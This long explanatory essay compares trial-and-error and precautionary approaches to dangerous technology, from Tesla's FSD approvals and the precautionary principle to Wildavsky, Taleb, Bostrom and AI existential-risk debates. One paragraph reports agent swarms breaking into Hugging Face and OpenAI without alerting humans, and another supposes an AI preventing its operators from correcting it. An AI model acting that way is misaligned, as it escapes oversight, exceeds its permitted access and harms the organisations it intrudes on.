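# Trial and Error or Precaution: The Dispute over How to Handle Dangerous Technology

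## What the dispute is about

When a new technology may do harm and nobody yet knows how much, a society can handle it in two broad ways. Under trial and error, people use the technology, watch for harm and correct it. Under precautionary control, a government or developer restricts the technology because of harm it expects but has not yet observed. People have argued for decades over which approach to take with technologies such as chemicals, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Since about 2023, the loudest arguments have been about artificial intelligence.

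Regulators have applied both approaches to Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). It steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authorities check afterwards, according to a comparison of the two systems by the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. Tesla therefore put a test version into customers' cars, and faults emerged on public roads. In February 2023, US safety regulators pressed the company into recalling all 362,758 cars that carried the software, because it could drive incorrectly around intersections and did not always follow speed limits, Fortune (2023) reported. The cars did not have to go to a garage. Tesla began sending out a corrected version over the air on 6 March, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*.

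In the European Union, by contrast, a vehicle authority must approve a system before it can go on the road. RDW, the Dutch authority, spent more than eighteen months on the European version of FSD. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists over 1,000 test runs, more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026 (The Next Web, *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised*, 2026), more than three years after the American recall. It is hard to say what the wait achieved, because the American and European versions differ and RDW warns against comparing them one to one.

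Within a week of the approval, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, sent the regulator a critical letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (ETSC, 2026). *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had pushed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a bill of €365,000. RDW increased the required reporting from yearly to monthly, and in the following months nearly 40,000 cars covered some 24 million kilometres without what it calls a relevant incident. In November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026), RDW granted Tesla's request to change the approved system so that it may exceed a speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. Speeding had also been one of the system's faults in the United States. Eighteen months of advance testing had not removed the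 need for later corrections, and in practice most regimes mix the two strategies.

A mixture of trial and error and precaution works for cars because the damage, though it can be terrible, is limited. A crash may kill the people in the car, but the engineers, the regulator and other drivers survive, and the software can be changed. The dispute is sharpest over technologies that might leave no one able to make such corrections. An irrecoverable failure is one after which those affected cannot try again, so whether a failure counts as irrecoverable depends on whether "those affected" means a passenger, a company, a country, or everybody.

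### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a possible harm before anyone has proven it. The idea goes back to German environmental law of the 1970s. Its versions differ so much that two people can both endorse the principle and still disagree about nearly every case.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a conference in Rio de Janeiro. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a government may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures, though states apply this approach "according to their capabilities". The principle rules out only that one excuse for doing nothing, so a government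 may still decline to act on an uncertain but alarming threat because the remedy is too expensive. The burden of proof stays with whoever wants the restriction. They have to show a serious threat and a sensible remedy, but they no longer have to prove the chain of cause and effect.

The strong version dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, treaty negotiators, scholars and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave injured people to prove what harmed them. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, and it places the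 burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It omits the phrases "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective" from the Rio wording. SEHN interpreted the statement as a demand that those responsible for an activity "vouch for its harmlessness". IATP's *The Precautionary Principle*, a commentary from the same year, divides the statement into four parts and puts first a duty to take anticipatory action, whereas the governments at Rio had only ruled out a reason for delay.

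The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) shows how a single edit can turn weak precaution into strong. The board of the American environmental organisation adopted this two-sentence policy, whose second sentence is the Rio sentence on scientific uncertainty with the word "cost-effective" removed. The first sentence puts the burden of proving harmlessness on the proponent.

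Suppose a firm wants to sell a new solvent, and the studies so far neither link it to illness nor rule a link out. With no precautionary rule, the firm may sell the solvent until somebody proves that it does damage. Under the Rio wording, extended to health, a regulator may restrict the solvent now if it can argue that the suspected illness is serious and the restriction is worth its cost, but it may also decide to wait. Under the Wingspread wording, the firm may not sell the solvent until it has made the case that the solvent is safe. The rules lead to different results here because the evidence is inconclusive, and they would mostly agree if good studies had settled the question. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters most for the technologies that people understand least, which include nearly all of the newest ones.

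The amount of proof required matters as much as who must supply it. Nobody can show that a solvent or a car is harmless in every use, so a regulator that demanded such proof would approve nothing. Tesla had to wait for permission, as a proponent would under the Wingspread rule, but RDW tested whether the system met a set of written requirements. As part of that test, it compared data from test cars running FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it. (RDW first announced that FSD was safer than other driver-assistance systems, and later described it as "at least as safe".) Critics of the strong principle usually attack the literal demand for harmlessness, but its defenders can reply that actual approval regimes rarely make that demand.

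### The word "safetyism"

The term "safetyism" was first applied to students. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularised it in their 2018 book *The Coddling of the American Mind*. *The fragile generation and the coddling of young minds* (Reisz, 2018) reports that they used it to sum up a change they saw on American campuses from around 2015. In *The Safety Police*, Haidt and Lukianoff define it as a culture in which safety has become "a sacred value", so that people refuse to make the trade-offs that other practical and moral concerns demand, "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger".

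They also make a claim about effects. Protected children become more fragile, and adults who see this protect them more, which makes them more fragile still. The authors compare this to keeping children from peanuts, which backfired. This charge is separate from the one about sacred values, and someone could be guilty of either without the other. It also has a longer history in arguments about technology, since the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1980s that societies become safer by meeting dangers and recovering from them.

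Hobart and Huber (2023) brought the word "safetyism" to AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Against Safetyism*, they used it to criticize people who warned that advanced AI might escape human control. They argue in the essay's opening, which RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* reproduces, that the doom scenarios rest on questionable assumptions: that engineers cannot build in safety measures, that nobody can contain an AI, and that a superintelligent one will invariably turn evil. Solana, the editor at the online magazine Pirate Wires, added a note granting that concern about AI was generally justified but suggesting that safetyism might be more dangerous than the field's existential worries. Hobart and Huber adopted that idea in their 2024 book, *Boom*. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints, they warn that the obsession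 with alignment, meaning the effort to make an AI's aims match human ones, could hold back progress so much that it becomes "an existential risk in itself".

By the end of 2023 the dispute had a second insult, "decel", for anyone who wanted AI development to decelerate. Gulf Times' *Backlash to backlash* (2023) describes a Silicon Valley split between "accelerationists" and "decels". Not every critic uses these labels. A commenter on the newsletter Roots of Progress denied wanting to play safety down, but objected to too much of it too soon, and to the wrong kind. The commenter made the case for trial and error without relying on a theory about anyone's sacred values, arguing that people cannot foresee the details of effective safety measures but can improve them as the technology develops.

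"Safetyism" is a term critics use to fault their opponents. Its meaning changed when people extended it from campus life to technology. Haidt and Lukianoff used it for excessive concern about unlikely or trivial dangers, whereas the people Hobart and Huber criticize fear human extinction. Those people may be wrong about the probability, but someone who gives up a great deal to avoid a real chance of extinction is making a trade-off that may well be worthwhile.

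Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, disagrees with the charge that safety advocates want to eliminate every source of risk, whatever the consequences. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) says this does not fit the AI safety community, which has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. People in the safety community think in expected values and like bets similar to those of venture capitalists, with a small chance of a huge payoff. Toner has a different criticism, which is that she thinks parts of the community lean too far towards central control.

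The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a technology for a year forgoes benefits worth 1 unit, and that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. If the delay lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, it prevents 5 units of harm on average and is worthwhile. If it lowers the chance by a twentieth of a point, it prevents only half a unit, and someone reasoning by expected value would go ahead without the delay. Someone who held safety sacred would choose the delay in both cases.

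Toner is describing friends and colleagues, so the account calls for some care, but an opponent describes them in much the same way. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 written exchange between Clara Collier and Jason Crawford, Crawford speaks for a movement that wants faster technological progress. He complains that effective altruists calculate too much, that they trust a model over their intuition and will put a probability on anything, including the chance of AI catastrophe, "p(doom)". Crawford's side prefers to say that there are too many unknown unknowns to give a number. Collier, who edits Asterisk magazine and is a utilitarian or close to one, answers that the numbers are poor but the question is not unknowable, since the worry rests on technologies that exist now and on how they may perform over the next few years or decades.

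This is a stronger criticism than the one implied by "safetyism", and it identifies a real weakness. If the 1,000 in the example were a million, as it might be for someone who counts all future generations, even a twentieth of a percentage point would be worth 500 units, so almost any reduction in risk would outweigh almost any delay. An observer would find it hard to distinguish that person from someone who treats safety as sacred. Toner's objection refutes the claim that these people refuse to weigh trade-offs, but whether they are weighing the right things is still an open question.

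### Why AI made an old dispute urgent

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the idea. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a superintelligence posed an existential risk, trial and error could fail in two ways. People must survive a mistake to correct it, and extinction would leave no one to do so. They must also still be able to change the technology. Tesla could update its fleet in March 2023 because a car can't prevent its maker from changing it, but a system that could out-think its operators might prevent them from correcting it.

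Many of the people who build AI take the possibility seriously. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement, quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey measures opinion, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on what it will do to the world. But the results show that the concern isn't limited to outsiders and company publicists.

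On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others soon called for a slowdown. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) discusses these events alongside a series of incidents that the companies had disclosed over two months. In the most striking, swarms of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to break into the software platform Hugging Face and into OpenAI without alerting any human.

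People who favour trial and error could see the same incident as a fault that someone caught in time. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing defenders of technological progress, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that such tools can do terrible damage. In Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong. They still agree with the people who give those warnings that societies spend far too little on guarding against catastrophe. They cite a 2019 report, published just before Covid, which estimated that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Some people are outright enthusiasts for speed, including the "effective accelerationists" and some powerful investors, but many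 critics of precaution hold positions closer to those in these two articles.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether developers should need permission to release AI systems. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 op-ed in Common Dreams, bases its argument on compensation law. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims, but all of these assume that money can make good the harm. No fund can pay for an existential catastrophe, so the op-ed calls for licences, independent tests before deployment and a legal power to halt development. Crawford also wants thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but he opposes requiring an agency to approve each system first, especially an agency that believes its job is to make sure that AI is "proven safe".

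## The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) is the most thorough defence of trial and error. Wildavsky was arguing against the environmental economist David Pearce's rule that nobody should introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. He called this "trial without error" and thought it would make people less safe. Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper had already provided some of the reasoning for his case, and David Deutsch and Nassim Taleb later added to it. Their combined argument is that nobody can foresee most of the dangers of a new technology, so people have to discover them through use. As long as the failures stay small, people can learn from them how to do better. A society that learns this way grows richer and more knowledgeable, which protects it even against dangers that nobody imagined.

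### "Trial without error"

Wildavsky first defended the idea just after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down at the end of March 1979. A few months earlier, he had published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated 1 April to the journal that published the article, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted him.

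Wildavsky argued that people who must know how an action will turn out before they take it cannot do anything new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because it requires ruling out one hypothetical accident after another. First models are rarely reliable, but engineers remove the faults as they gain experience, and a society that stops this process early is left with the faults that remain. Wildavsky quoted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who called the world "the largest laboratory" and said that waiting until all the facts are in was itself an experiment, at least as risky as the others.

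In the letter, Wildavsky also made the less familiar argument that precautions against every conceivable accident cost so much that small firms drop out and a few large organisations take over. These organisations tend to respond to trouble in the same way, so they may all be wrong at once when something unexpected happens. By then, society has spent the resources it would need to recover. He therefore wanted variety in the energy supply, and wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

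He still saw a need for prevention. He used "anticipation" to mean predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and "resilience" to mean the capacity to absorb unforeseen harm, repair it and learn from it. He conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond. He argued that society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and expect to deal with the rest as they arise.

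### How risks to the parts protect the whole

*Searching for Safety* turned this into a theory. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book and four others, the sociologist James Short (1990) identifies three propositions underlying the theory. The principle of uncertainty holds that nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. The axiom of connectedness holds that the same acts and objects produce both safety and harm, so nobody can remove the harm and keep the safety. The rule of sacrifice holds that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks.

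Much of the case against bans is that risks are connected, so reducing one can increase another. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Walter Olson's review of the book in *Reason*, gives everyday examples. When a government bans the sweetener cyclamate, people consume more saccharin. When needless precautions raise air fares, more people drive between cities. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, Wildavsky also worried that a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use could be replaced by one about which people know much less. He therefore judged a technology by its "net benefit" rather than by whether it did any harm.

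The bolder rule of sacrifice holds that a system cannot adapt to changing conditions if its parts never face danger. In a market, some restaurants go bankrupt, others copy what worked, and diners eat better as a result. A government that rescues every large firm from failure prevents this. Wildavsky found the same pattern in nature. The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts how he borrowed the ecologist C. S. Holling's finding that populations in harsh, fluctuating climates withstand extremes better than those in mild, steady ones.

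A population of insects can recover from a cold winter even if most of the insects die. When the population is made up of people, it matters whose lives are sacrificed for the whole. Short objected that Wildavsky adds up total benefits and harms but gives little attention to who gets which, and that vague future benefits are unlikely to reassure people who may suffer from the errors of others.

The rule also depends on failures staying separate. If a plant has three safety devices that each fail one time in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a flood that disables all three comes one time in a thousand, the risk is about a thousand times higher. Short called this caveat critical and pointed to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued in 1984 that large systems with tightly linked parts are prone to such accidents. The more closely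 a technology links the parts of a society, the less likely it is that a failure in one part will protect the others.

Wildavsky chose between anticipation and resilience by asking how well people can predict a danger and how well they know what to do about it. He favoured anticipation only where both predictability and knowledge are high. A town that floods every spring and knows how to build a dyke should build one. In all other cases he recommended relying more on resilience. A city can't predict which house will burn next, but it knows how to put out fires, so it keeps a fire brigade. If astronomers predicted an asteroid strike that nobody could prevent, stores of food and plans for rebuilding would help more than further forecasts. Against a new disease that nobody foresaw and nobody can treat, only general resources help, such as laboratories, money and competent organisations.

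The effects of new technologies are nearly always uncertain, so resilience is almost always the better strategy on this grid. Anticipation has to meet a high standard because it requires so much knowledge. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write that a government would have to know the nature of the harm, its probability, and a remedy that works without making matters worse.

One case in Short's review complicates the choice between anticipation and resilience. In 1981 an electrical fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, released toxic coolant from a transformer and spread contaminated soot through the building and into the streets. The state's fire code required owners to seal ventilation shafts near a mechanical room, which would have confined the contamination to that room, but New York State had exempted itself from the code. A fire was predictable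 and the remedy was known, so anticipation was the better strategy by Wildavsky's own grid. More than twenty organisations then struggled to agree on what the danger was and who was responsible for it, although they had modern science to draw on. Resilience depends on institutions that somebody has to set up beforehand. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who had earlier written a book with Wildavsky, similarly described anticipatory institutions as one source of a population's resilience.

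The grid also does not account for the size of a loss. A mild rash and a pandemic could fall in the same square if people knew equally little about both. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but this is an exception added to the theory, and no one could tell from his two questions alone when to make it.

### Knowledge that no regulator has

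The economist Friedrich Hayek had explained decades earlier why a central authority lacks much of the knowledge it needs. In his 1945 essay on economic planning, "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week, and that the people who have it could never pass all of it on to a planner. Prices let them coordinate anyway. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and buyers use less, though most of them have no idea what happened. The same reasoning applies to safety. A nurse or a mechanic may know things about how a device fails that never reach the agency responsible for it. Decentralised decision-making lets such people act on what they know.

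In 1945 Hayek wrote about knowledge that already existed but was scattered. A diligent regulator can collect at least some such knowledge through hearings and incident reports. Wildavsky made the stronger claim that much of the knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries the technology. Hayek later moved in this direction, describing competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know.

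Prices leave out harm to third parties. A factory that poisons a river does not pay for the dead fish unless a law requires it to. Hayek acknowledged this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), citing smoke and deforestation, and accepted rules on the use of poisonous substances. Short raised a related doubt about incentives, which matter because others cannot learn from an error that is hidden. Wildavsky called capitalism the best process known for using mistakes to do better, which assumes that companies' short-term interests are compatible with learning from their errors. Short wrote that empirical studies had often found otherwise, and that governments also cut corners and conceal information.

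The philosopher Karl Popper made a political version of the argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which distinguished piecemeal from utopian social engineering. A piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what he expected, and corrects it. If a utopian remakes the whole society to a blueprint and something goes wrong, nobody can tell which of the many changes caused it, and rulers who have committed themselves fully to the plan have a motive to silence complaints. Wildavsky drew on similar ideas in 1979 when he wrote that science advances mostly by rejecting hypotheses, and that the essence of democracy is being able to remove bad leaders from office.

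By Popper's standard, a plan to control an entire field of technology based on a forecast looks utopian. But the standard also constrains innovators, whose steps must be small enough for people to trace cause and effect, and whose critics must be free to report what went wrong. A company that releases a product to hundreds of millions of people within a few weeks isn't obviously practising piecemeal engineering, even though no government planned the release.

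### Wealth and knowledge as protection

According to the tables in the Econlib article, the annual death rate in the United States fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003. Deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88%, and tuberculosis deaths fell from 185 per 100,000 to 0.3. Over the same period, Americans widely adopted cars, industrial chemicals and electrical equipment. Wildavsky reasoned that if society gets safer even as new hazards are introduced, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Cancer deaths rose from 68 per 100,000 to 191, but he attributed this largely to people living long enough to get cancer.

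In this account, wealth is the main thing that makes people safer. It pays for food, housing and sanitation, and it leaves a reserve for whatever goes wrong, predicted or not. The article cites a calculation by Peter Huber, a liability lawyer, that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. An expensive safety rule can therefore kill people by leaving them with less money. Olson gives the example of a rule that costs consumers $50 million for each life it saves. If consumers would have prevented one death with every $10 million they kept (a figure chosen only for illustration), the rule leads to five deaths for each life it saves.

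In a sympathetic review that shares the book's title, *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman (1988) agreed that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that further increases in income always make them safer. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer. Infant mortality was higher in the United States than in most other industrial countries. Past a certain point, more income can bring more stress, alcohol and rich food. The argument is therefore strongest for poor countries and weaker against a rule that costs a rich country a small share of its income.

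Short questioned whether trial and error deserved the credit for longer lives. Many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and discovering them allowed people to guard against them. Governments had organised much of the monitoring of public health, and Short thought that Wildavsky's preferences would have left little room for it. The decline of typhoid, which was killing 27 Americans per 100,000 a year in the early 1900s, fits this account. Cities achieved much of the decline through anticipation, by filtering and chlorinating their drinking water. A defender of Wildavsky can reply that the cities had learned from earlier epidemics and found out which treatments worked by trying them. Both are true, and the mortality figures can't show how much each contributed.

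The physicist David Deutsch rests the case on knowledge instead of wealth. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he treats wealth as the range of physical changes people can bring about, which depends on what they know. He argues that problems are inevitable but soluble with the right knowledge, and that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. Nobody can foresee the problems that future discoveries or nature will bring, so precautions cannot cover them. A society that stops creating knowledge in order to stay safe will lack the means to deal with the next plague or asteroid. This is a better argument against halting progress than Wildavsky's mortality figures, because it doesn't depend on past trends continuing. But a soluble problem can still kill everyone before anyone solves it, and Deutsch does not promise that people will find solutions in time.

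Deutsch's account also helps answer Short's complaint that Wildavsky relied too heavily on experience and neglected theory. Short thought it arguable that people predict badly largely because they lack good theories, in which case people seeking safety should put most of their effort into basic science. Deutsch follows Popper, who held that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, and who often said that people can let their theories die in their place. An engineer who works out on paper that a bridge will fall has corrected an error without hurting anybody. This amendment makes the case for trial and error more plausible, but its defenders have to admit that thinking ahead can reveal some of the errors that Wildavsky relied on accidents to reveal.

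### Small losses and large gains

Taleb (2012), a former options trader, gives the argument a mathematical form in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*. He argues that trial and error works when the gains are large and the errors are small or harmless. He calls such a bet "convex", after the upward curve of its payoffs on a graph. Trial and error does not always work, he says, because errors also make planes crash and buildings collapse.

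Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials that cost 1 unit each, and each has a 2% chance of paying 100 units. On average, two trials succeed, for a payout of 200 and a net gain of 100. The experimenter can lose at most the 100 units spent. The chance of no success is about 13%, and the chance of exactly one, which only recovers the cost, is about 27%. In the remaining 60% of cases, the experimenter makes a profit without having known in advance which trials would succeed.

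Taleb recommends running as many trials as possible, each as cheap as possible. Someone who put all 100 units into a single trial would have a 98% chance of losing everything. The expected return would usually be worse too, because spending a hundred times as much on a discovery does not make it a hundred times more valuable. His historical example is the search for the first antimicrobial drugs, in which Gerhard Domagk and others ran hundreds of trials of dyes without much understanding of the biology behind the results.

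Uncertainty can even help if people can keep the good results and discard the bad ones. An experiment that is equally likely to improve a product by 10 units or worsen it by 10 has an average effect of zero. If the experimenter can discard the bad version, the average rises to 5, and if the possible changes double to 20 units, it rises to 10. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which implies that if F(x) is the larger of x and zero, the average of F(x) is at least F of the average of x. Taleb gives the example of a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if it is an improvement.

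All this assumes that losses are capped. The cook can throw the hummus away, but nobody can discard a chemical that has reached the groundwater. If each of *n* trials brings a certain loss of *c* and a chance *p* of gaining *G*, the expected net gain is *n*(*pG* − *c*). If each trial also carries a chance *q* of a disaster with a loss of *L*, the expected net gain is *n*(*pG* − *c* − *qL*). With a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per trial in the example, a loss of 1,000 units per disaster would cancel the whole expected gain, and a loss of 5,000 would turn it into an expected loss of 400. Yet about 90% of those who ran all 100 trials would see no disaster, and most of them would conclude that their method worked well. Taleb himself recommends strict precaution against risks of ruin.

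### From chemicals to artificial intelligence

The philosopher Max More turned the outlook into a rule for making decisions, the "proactionary principle", after a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) asked a mailing list to comment on a nearly final draft, and *The Proactionary Principle* (2008) gives a later wording with ten component principles. The principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, the reverse of the Wingspread statement. The firm with the new solvent could sell it until a regulator showed that the harm was both significantly likely and severe. Any restriction would then have to be proportionate and narrow, and have a review date. More also requires decision makers to estimate what people lose by giving up a technology, and to treat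 technological risks the same way as natural ones.

More's rules for setting priorities conflict when the danger is extinction. He ranks immediate threats above remote ones, proven threats above hypothetical ones, and irreversible harm above transient harm. An AI catastrophe is both hypothetical and irreversible, and his rules don't establish which property matters more. His demand for significant probability could also exclude a disaster that is unlikely but very large, even though he asks people to prefer the measure with the highest expected value. Kevin Kelly, on The Technium, cut the ten principles to five and put anticipation first, so the proactionary approach can include planning ahead. The choice of principle is also partly a choice between interests. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, a comparison of the precautionary and proactionary principles, observe that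 people whose water is at stake may do better if everyone waits for more certainty.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer, who credits *Searching for Safety* as his inspiration, turned the same argument into a legal default. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He argued that society can deal with most problems after they appear, through lawsuits, consumer protection law and changing habits. His model is the commercial internet, which American governments of the 1990s largely allowed to develop without prior approval.

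Thierer's default relies heavily on the courts, and Wildavsky's own allies disagreed about how well that works. Wildavsky thought American injury law had once served resilience well because it fitted the remedy to the harm in each case. By the 1980s, he complained, strict liability had turned it into another form of anticipation, and doctors were ordering unnecessary tests to avoid lawsuits. The complaint surprised Katzman, since compensation spreads the cost of accidents and may make people more willing to accept new technologies. Short doubted that the older law had worked so well, since it had been responsible for much callousness in the nineteenth century and injury law had not effectively deterred companies from causing injuries that take years to show. Victims of such injuries can be compensated only if they find out which company was responsible and it still exists and can pay.

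In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned the argument into a moral accusation. He holds that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He argues that medicine is primitive compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can reduce deaths from car crashes, pandemics, friendly fire in war and other causes. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that this would have been a powerful argument if he had stopped there. But he added a list of enemies, which 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* also quotes. He says these enemies are ideas, not people, and they include the precautionary principle, existential risk and risk management.

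Andreessen's lasting contribution to the argument is to count the people who die because of delay. They are real, though nobody will ever know their names, and regulators seldom take the blame for their deaths. Calling those deaths "murder" adds nothing to the point and equates failing to rescue someone with killing them. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and raised the question of the lives that AI might end. Once both kinds of death count, the dispute depends on how many of each to expect. If faster AI saved a million lives a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion of them by more than one in 8,000.

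Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber dispute that AI carries such a chance. Besides questioning assumptions about containment and built-in safety in "Against Safetyism", they object to the idea that natural selection would shape a future AI as it shaped animals, and to the human motives that doom scenarios attribute to machines. The case for trial and error in AI needs an argument of this kind, because Taleb's arithmetic holds only if losses are capped. But a questionable assumption may still be true. In the example above, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 5,000-unit disaster makes the programme a net loss, so Hobart and Huber would need to show that the chance is much smaller than that or that the damage would be limited.

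Hobart and Huber's book *Boom* adds a theory of how a cautious society can start experimenting again. They argue that an intolerance of risk has spread through every part of society and caused technological stagnation, and that financial bubbles are among the most powerful remedies. In a bubble, investors who share a vision of the future fund many experiments at once, so failures that would have been spread over decades happen at the same time. By 1894 a quarter of the American railway system was in bankruptcy, but the tracks remained, and customers benefited from cheap freight long afterwards. Like their opponents, Hobart and Huber warn of catastrophe, writing that "only innovation-accelerating bubbles can prevent the apocalypse" (quoted in Blockworks' *Book review*).

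The railway example partly answers Short's complaint about fairness, since many of the losers were investors who had chosen to speculate and many of the winners were members of the public. But in the housing crash of 2008, people who had never bet on house prices lost their jobs. Bubbles are also an awkward example of learning from error. The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?* notes that Hobart and Huber regard a self-referential belief system as central to how a bubble works, so that members stop trying to persuade outsiders and act on their conviction. People in that state will find it hard to notice that they are wrong. The correction comes when the bubble bursts, and it does some good only if, as with the railways, enough remains for others to use.

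## The case that some failures allow no second attempt

When American railway companies went bankrupt in the 1890s, their tracks remained, and other people could use them and learn from the bankruptcies. A large enough disaster would leave nobody to use what remained or learn from what happened. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that people cannot use trial and error against such disasters. He sorted risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a local group or all of humankind) and by whether the victims can recover. Car theft is a personal risk from which victims recover. Genocide is a local risk from which the people attacked do not recover. An existential risk threatens all of humankind with a disaster from which it could not recover.

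### Practice on the wrong disasters

Bostrom traces people's instincts and institutions for handling danger to long experience with wild animals, poisonous food, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. These things happened many times, and each time the survivors could change what they did. They were terrible, but none of them decided the long-term fate of the species. He thinks humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the rare impact of a large asteroid or comet, so no society has had any practice with such risks. He calls the usual method of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable" for them. He argues that people have to anticipate new kinds of threat and act early, even though this requires real moral and economic sacrifices.

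Countries tend to spend too little on reducing the risk of extinction, because each one benefits when another pays. Future generations have the most to lose, but they can't contribute.

Bostrom thought the core wisdom of the precautionary principle was that people must act on their best current estimate of a danger, even if the danger later turns out never to have existed. He did not endorse stronger versions, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, which he thought could easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

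In a 2013 restatement, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom listed permanent stagnation, along with extinction, as a way humanity could lose its future. By that definition, a ban that froze technology for ever could itself be an existential catastrophe. As a rule of thumb, he proposed maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without such a catastrophe. He also argued that people don't yet know what the best future would look like, so they should protect their ability to find out and change course. Wildavsky wanted resilience for much the same reason, but for societies that had already suffered harm.

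The two men disagree most sharply about dangers that nobody has foreseen. Bostrom asks for foresight, but his list of threats includes a catch-all entry for those he has failed to imagine. Wildavsky would rely on resilience, but that requires survivors. If each is right about the other's weakness, people have no good defence against an unforeseen existential danger except to take fewer or smaller steps into the unknown. Bostrom accepts that people can learn about some existential risks from smaller events, since small meteors help scientists estimate the risk from large ones. But he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no smaller versions to learn from.

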